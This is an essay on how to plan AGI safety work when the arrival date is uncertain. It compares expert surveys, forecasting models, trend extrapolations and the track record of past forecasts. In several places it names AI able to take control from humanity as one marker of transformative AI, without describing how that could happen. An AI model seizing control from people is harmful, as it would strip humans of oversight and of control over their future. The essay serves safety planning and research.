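# Designing AGI safety strategies when the arrival date is unknown

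## Why AGI safety plans cannot rely on a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. The heads of some leading AI companies expect it within a few years, while other researchers put it in the 2050s or later. AI safety work includes technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, and the laws, institutions and international agreements that would limit the damage if control failed. Much of this has to begin years before it is needed, so it cannot wait for agreement on a date, and the people who do or fund it are implicitly betting on one.

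Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or being able to take control from humans. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Forecasters usually quote the median, the date by which they think arrival is 50% likely. Some also give an 80% interval, which runs from the date by which they think arrival is 10% likely to the date by which they think it is 90% likely.

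These figures can differ widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI as defined above. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. The cumulative probability therefore takes about three years to rise from 10% to 50%, and more than twenty to rise from 50% to 90%. This asymmetry is to be expected, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but has no fixed latest date. If asked for a single year, Kokotajlo could honestly say 2028 or 2030, but neither answer would include the one-in-ten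 chance of arrival after 2050.

For planning, it helps to divide the possible arrival dates into three windows: early (by the end of 2029), middle (2030 to 2039), and late (2040 or later, including never). Even Kokotajlo's forecast gives each window a real chance.

### How long safety work takes

The date matters because safety measures differ so much in lead time, the time between starting work and seeing an effect. A company can cut off access to a dangerous model in a day. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years, which includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for it to come out, and then a year or more before it influences anyone. A research field takes longer. When Ord first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has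 hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them.

Public institutions are no quicker. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that research programmes take years to mature and that computing infrastructure takes a long time to procure and build. Better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work before they can absorb a shock. States must negotiate and ratify a treaty before it binds them, and they will first want a way to verify each other's compliance. Even keeping an annual report up to date is hard. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two interim updates that autumn because AI capabilities had advanced faster than its reporting cycle.

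Safety work that is unfinished when AGI arrives may be of little use. A bill still in committee has no legal force, and a field whose first students are halfway through their doctorates has produced few results. Some unfinished work can still help. For example, a half-built set of tests for dangerous capabilities can still detect some of them. But Sarma and colleagues concede that, under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not mature in time. They take this as a reason to start immediately and to prioritize whatever planners can do quickly.

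Planners who expect AGI too late end up with unfinished work, but those who plan only for the short run may never start the projects that would have mattered most. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord thinks quicker options beat most projects of this kind over three years, but over longer horizons the slow projects can achieve far more because their growth compounds.

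### Choosing the event that counts as the deadline

A planner has to define an event before estimating when it will happen. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, and outsiders may not know. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

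The gaps between these stages could be long or short. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, because software spreads over existing networks. A capable enough AI might also help deploy itself, which would make the history of older technologies a poor guide. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

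Sarma and colleagues report that in wargaming exercises in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. The RAND team recommends tying each policy to the event that should trigger it. Security measures should follow capabilities, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. Policies on jobs and education can follow observed economic effects, which usually leave more time for adjustment, provided that governments have set up the means to respond beforehand. Support for research and for training talent should continue throughout, because stopping and restarting it with every new forecast is costly.

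Ord needs a deadline for the broader purpose of planning strategies and careers, and he chooses the point at which AI dramatically changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He uses this point because people mostly want their plans to pay off before it, and the upheaval is likely to disrupt any plan that finishes later. A system that matches human experts in a laboratory but has changed nothing outside it leaves most plans intact.

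Civilisational change is a sensible default deadline. However, mass unemployability and faster technological progress are changes in society, whereas the ability to take over is a capability that a system in a data centre could have while ordinary life went on as before. The deadline for research on keeping AI under control may therefore fall at RAND's earliest stage, however slowly the economy reacts, while the deadline for a retraining scheme may fall years later. Planners who use the default should still set an earlier deadline for anything that must be in place before a dangerous system first runs.

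### The objection that AGI is not one threshold

Some researchers think the question of when AGI will arrive is poorly defined because AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". A system may write software like an expert but fail at elementary reasoning about physical objects. If this unevenness persists, there is no single quantity to track, and there is no agreed way to combine strengths in one domain with weaknesses in another.

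The state of AI in December 2026 gives the objection a good deal of support. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the earlier trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a finding by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Whole pieces of paid work have proved much harder. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, the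 best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on the capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Sarma and colleagues accept part of the objection. If AGI means performing every task at the level of a human expert, they reply, the definition stays coherent however jagged the abilities are, because AI has not yet passed the human level everywhere. But jagged abilities make progress toward AGI harder to judge. A system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. They describe one attempt to measure this distance, in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) split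 general intelligence into ten domains and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with critical weaknesses in long-term memory. Such a score depends on how much weight each domain gets, which is what the disagreement was about in the first place. The RAND team would rather track several capabilities separately and have every forecaster state exactly what they are forecasting.

The strict definition, under which AGI arrives only when the last human advantage disappears, would also set planners' deadline too late for much of the important work. The same authors observe that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity or biology may appear before AGI under any definition.

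Ord replies in Forethought by comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountain, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the clear air above it. As hikers climb, the haze gradually thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, then thins out again. They cannot identify the step at which they enter or leave the cloud, but at some point they are plainly inside it, and later they are plainly above it. The two ideas still helped them plan the route: they brought ropes for the stretch with poor visibility and cameras for the view from the top. Vague concepts like these are most useful from a distance and least useful at the boundary.

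By that standard, "AGI" is becoming less useful as a planning term, because AI is now close enough to the threshold that people disagree about whether it has been crossed. Ord already found it debatable in early 2026 whether existing systems counted. In September the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had declared AGI to be here at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, took AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. This disagreement over the label doesn't change what anyone should do next. Whether AI has doubled the pace of technological progress, or could seize control, is also a matter of degree, but AI is still far enough from those points for the concepts to guide planners.

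### Three planning mistakes

Uncertainty about the date can lead people to make mistakes that a better forecast would not fix. The most common is to plan for a single date. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term and gets a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who prepares only for the most likely term therefore has a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Their plan includes no hedge against arrival before 2029 and makes no use of the extra years if AGI arrives late.

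A single date also misleads other people. Ord thinks most listeners would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, which is very different from what Kokotajlo believes. A named year can also pass without incident and discredit whoever named it. Ord expects some of this in 2027, since many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. He recommends planning with a broad distribution that gives real probability to dates from the next few years to many decades away.

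Choosing whichever credible date is convenient is a subtler error, because people who make it can quote experts in support. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as if it will. Ord worries that government ministers will do the same with AI and pick the credible date that requires them to do the least. A campaigner who wants emergency laws could likewise settle on 2027, or a researcher with a ten-year project on 2040. None of them would be justified in ignoring the other dates, even though the evidence may be too weak to rule out the one they chose.

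Others put off acting until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before the events happen, and by then only the crudest responses will remain. Sarma and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the practice of defence planners, who may disagree about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is but prepare for one anyway. Waiting for a particular piece of evidence is sometimes wise, though. A government can delay paying for mass retraining until it sees jobs disappear, if the programme is ready to expand. If it still has to pass the law, find the money and hire the staff at that point, the programme will reach the workers who lost their jobs years too late.

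## Collecting the forecasts and finding out why they disagree

A planner who cannot wait for experts to agree still needs to know what they disagree about. The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, which has surveyed researchers who publish at the top AI venues since 2016. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A separate question about when every occupation could be automated gave a 50% date of 2116.

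AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing until about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

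The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same group of people, including AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. Its spring 2026 survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives such a system an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives, expects it in 2050.

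That "if" is easy to drop. An 80% chance of arrival, times a 50% chance that arrival comes by 2050, leaves only about 40% by 2050. The same sum gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because the institute took the median of each answer separately.)

The shortest regularly published forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which uses a quantitative model to date several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is one that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone in the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discussed, matches the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.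 In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each dated the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with medians from November 2027 to January 2030. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

Two interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month added more forecasts. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, gives a chance of about one in three that superintelligence exists within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discuss an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI until it is more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo thinks this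 is more likely than not before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's figure at around 20%, and Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years.

| Forecaster and source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Years from 2026 to the median, or to the date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Sandkühler and colleagues | 2022 | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2060 | 34 |
| AI researchers, in Sandkühler and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 21 |
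| AI researchers, in Sandkühler and colleagues | October 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 90 |
| AI researchers, in Todd | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | 50% by about 2054 | Seems to have happened in September 2026; not yet formally validated |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | 24, if it happens |
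| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | 21, if it happens |
| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 | 3 |
| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 | 2 |
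| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 | 1 |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | 1 |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 1 |
| Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | 1 |
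| Kokotajlo, to Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | 2 |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | 2 |
| Erdil, to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | 14 |

Kokotajlo forecasts an Automated Coder in about one year, Erdil forecasts full automation in 14 years, and the LEAP experts forecast AGI in 24 years, even assuming it comes at all. A research field that takes a decade to build could be built well before AGI under the LEAP forecast, but would hardly have started by the time Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder.

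### Different events under different conditions

Some of these forecasts could all come true, one after another, because they describe different milestones. An Automated Coder might exist inside a single company, doing one kind of work, at a price no customer would pay. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and beat strong professionals at every desk job. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists, so the 80% is strictly a forecast of what experts will say. Such figures are easy to misread as the probability of the event itself. According to an update posted under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report that had presented 23% as the probability of a rapid-progress scenario. The panel had actually estimated what share of its own members would say that the scenario best matched events.

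*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people date under the same heading, including when AI takes over AI research, when it first has large effects on the physical world, and when human decisions no longer change the outcome.

Definitions can't account for the whole gap, though. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP left out physical work, required only 90% of the remaining tasks, and allowed up to five times the human cost. LEAP's event is easier on those counts, and its experts answered after more than two further years of rapid progress. Yet their median is three years later than the 2023 survey's. LEAP also required that the system be on sale and that a majority recognise it, which may explain part of the difference. The two groups of experts may also simply differ.

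Forecasters also attach different conditions to their forecasts. Christiano's one in three is conditional on developers not slowing down. Since August, AI Futures has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the forecasters had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had already been assuming it. The AI Impacts question asks respondents to assume only that science continues without disruption, while LEAP's panellists could allow for regulation, war or a financial crash. For anyone whose plan includes slowing AI down, the conditional dates are estimates of what happens if the plan fails.

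### The 69-year gap within one survey

Respondents to the 2023 survey predicted that all occupations would become automatable 69 years after all tasks. But a job is made of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. All occupations should therefore become automatable no later than all tasks.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both tasks and occupations. Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND report, suggest that full automation of labour takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would be reasonable if the survey had asked about deployment. The gap seems to come from the wording instead. Perhaps "every task" sounds like an abstract test, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and chief executives, and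 why they would be hard to replace.

Forecasts of the same event also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which they would give the event a certain probability, and others for its probability by a certain year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. For that reason AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations and recommends quoting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the respondents better than 2047 alone, since someone could also have quoted 2116 from the same survey.

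### How surveys, compute models and trends produce a date

Surveys can produce a forecast without a theory of how AI improves. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves, and takes the year when the average passes 50%. The result reflects what specialists believe, including things they can't easily put into a model, but it doesn't show why they believe it, and none of them has a track record on AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an older finding, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The median was 24 years ahead in both AI Impacts' 2023 survey and LEAP's 2026 survey.

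In compute-based models, the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, often by reference to the human brain, then projects spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to find when that much will be available. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* reached a median arrival date of around 2050 this way. Tom Davidson's later model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

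Such models make every assumption visible, but their answers depend heavily on a few that nobody knows well. Suppose the estimate of the computation required for AGI is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. That uncertainty spans a little over four years if the effective supply of computation grows fivefold a year, but about twenty years if it doubles every two years. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over ten years, algorithms become about 14 times as efficient at the 30% rate and about 59,000 times as efficient at the 200% rate. Analysts who put newer trends into these models get dates around 2030.

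Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. The most influential trend is in METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a human professional. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon requires a success rate of 80%. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recent models have improved faster.

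To get a date, a forecaster must also choose the horizon that would count as arrival. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's requirement for the Automated Coder was an 80% horizon of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take a little over nine doublings, which would end in late 2031 at seven months each, or in mid-2029 at four months each. The AI Futures model can give earlier dates because it lets the trend accelerate. Its developers call the uncertainty about that acceleration, and about which horizon to require, huge weaknesses of the method. It is even unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

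They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the excess over 1. In August Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest credible value, the same calculation would give a date two years later. Much of the evidence for the current uplift comes from employees' own reports, and employees may overrate the tools they use.

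Uplift, time horizons and company revenue all led the AI Futures model to similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging. It deserves some weight, but less than agreement among three independent measurements would, because the same authors chose the inputs for all three estimates. They acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have subconsciously leaned toward their existing views.

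LEAP allows a rare comparison of forecasting methods on a single event. It asked when an AI would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. But Mythos Preview had already passed three hours while the survey was still open, and even at the old seven-month doubling time, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. So the experts either expected the trend to slow sharply or did not base their answers on it. Wording cannot explain the gap between their forecasts and the trend, and eight-hour tasks are far closer to present abilities than AGI is.

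### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, April 2025) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing its scenario. By the start of 2026, his median for the Automated Coder alone was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved that date up to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

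New METR data and newly tested models caused part of the April revision. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based mostly on measurement. He cut the required horizon from three years to one because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, which is a matter of judgement. In the simple calculation above, the faster doubling brings arrival forward by about 14 months and the lower requirement by about six.

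The November revision was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the histories to match a smaller speed-up in May made the median later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

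The update is serious evidence that research is accelerating, but it depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The authors published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not determine why their model had been wrong. Selecting the model runs that fit the observation does not correct whatever made it look so unlikely. Mowshowitz read the same evidence and agreed with the direction of the update, but still put the probability of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

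### Disputes over scaling, diffusion and takeoff

People who agree on what event they are forecasting and have seen the same data can still give dates decades apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of this gap to disagreement about whether present methods are enough. Those who think more computing power and gradual refinement will be sufficient expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Others think AI needs targeted innovations, which suggests a date between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. The most sceptical, who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits, put AGI in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models cannot plan and lack an internal model of the world, though even he has said that human-level AI could take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

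The sceptics can point to AI's failures on unfamiliar problems and to the risk that developers may run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some add that present systems cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their successors. That argument has weakened this year. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October, and that the four sources of progress he identified in early 2025 are all still working. Success in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, does not prove that the same methods will produce long-term memory or good judgement in messy work. Steady overall progress also would not make every ability predictable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers as soon as users prompted them to work step by step. It also reports that researchers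 disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

Separately, sceptics about diffusion, the spread of a capability through the economy, expect regulation, liability, the need for robots and slow-moving organisations to delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later, even if AGI comes early. In early 2025, a METR trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed they had become 20% faster. Research on Denmark's labour market found that AI had very little effect through early 2024. These results are becoming dated, and a METR study from February 2026 found speed-ups of 4% to 20%. METR thought these were underestimates because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

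Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about takeoff, the growth of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it, and specifically about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs doing research with a fixed stock of chips keep finding better ways to use them, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for vast amounts of training data will then disappear fairly quickly. Hardware, data or missing theoretical insights could also hold progress back for a decade or more even after AI does all the research.

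Patel reports that the two men did not think their probabilities were very far apart, but their medians are. If the feedback loop works, it probably brings the most capable systems within a few years. Otherwise, progress has to wait for more chips and data. Kokotajlo gives the fast path slightly more than a 50% chance, so his median falls on it. Erdil gives it about 20%, so his median falls on the slow path, in 2040. Raising Erdil's figure to just over 50% would make his median more than a decade earlier, even if none of his other views changed.

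Forecasts also seem to vary with where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, although 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see unpublished systems. But they also chose to work there, often hold a financial stake, and may generalise too much from a good year in their own laboratory. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each factor contributes to the disagreement while the companies keep the relevant productivity data private.

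### Has the spread narrowed, or only moved?

Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that "long" timelines had become remarkably short. Toner recalls that it was once bold to expect anything like human-level AI before 2050. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. In Toner's account, one side of the debate at that time wanted to prepare for a technology that might be a couple of decades away, and the other thought preparing would be a waste of time. Now people who call themselves sceptics of short timelines may have the 2030s in mind.

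The surveys support this, though the change came late. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) compared a forecast of 2061 from the 2016 survey with an initial figure of 2059 for 2022. Over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast moved more than a decade earlier. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the date fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Erdil has also moved his forecast earlier, from a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, as reported by Forethought, to 2040 for full automation.

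The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts has narrowed in years but widened as a ratio. In spring 2025, Erdil's median was about 20 years away and Kokotajlo's about three. Today they are about 14 years and one year away. The two forecasts don't cover exactly the same event, but the difference between the medians has shrunk from roughly 17 years to 13, while the ratio has doubled from about seven to 14. The disagreement has become harder to plan around for anyone deciding whether a five-year project is worth starting.

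Some groups' forecasts have converged. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so it fell further behind the experts'. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts had medians about two years apart, but the dates by which each forecaster was 90% confident ranged from 2030 to 2070.

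The LEAP experts' answers imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, under a definition stricter than most. Their dates are among the latest in the table, but they still give the early and middle windows too much probability to ignore. They would disagree with Kokotajlo about how much of today's effort should assume that only a year or two remains, but their forecasts don't justify putting off preparation until the 2040s.

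## Checking how well AI forecasts have done

One way to choose between these forecasters is to compare their past results. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. Testing this takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes. If AGI arrives in 2029, that won't prove that someone who gave it a 20% chance by then was wrong, because one in five such events should happen. The arrival would favour a rival's 60% forecast over the 20% one by a factor of three, but that rival might say 60% about everything.

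AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can have a record of forecasting it. Skill on other questions may not carry over. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a person can be well calibrated on whether an AI will pass 90% on a particular test next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match humans in general. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting, while superforecasters have that skill but lack the technical knowledge. There is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

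### Ninety-five old predictions

People have been predicting when AGI will arrive since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which give a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the date by which the forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving if there was one. These years varied widely, and gaps of half a century were common. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years. A cynical explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check the prediction during the researcher's career. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had placed AI about as far ahead as the others did.

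The paper also concluded that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but that finding was an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala thought the column recorded whether the predictor was an expert, but it seems to have recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. People working specifically on AGI had put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The data are thin, but the groups do seem to have differed.

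Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor predictions has held up better. People develop good judgement on tasks that they repeat and get quick feedback on, and forecasting AGI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. The two also distinguished "grind", meaning steady work and money, from insight. Project managers can forecast grind fairly well, but nobody knows when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as one example, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

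### The record on settled questions

A decade ago, the usual complaint was that people had repeatedly oversold AI, which was partly why Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. In the first, in 2021, professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They guessed too low, as did forecasters in the follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts guessed even lower.

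Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI had progressed faster than almost everyone expected. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The table compares Todd's main examples with two closer sources: the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier LEAP survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

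| Question | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
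| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Seems to have happened in September 2026; not yet formally validated | Todd |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Small (most forecasters) | Small | Todd |

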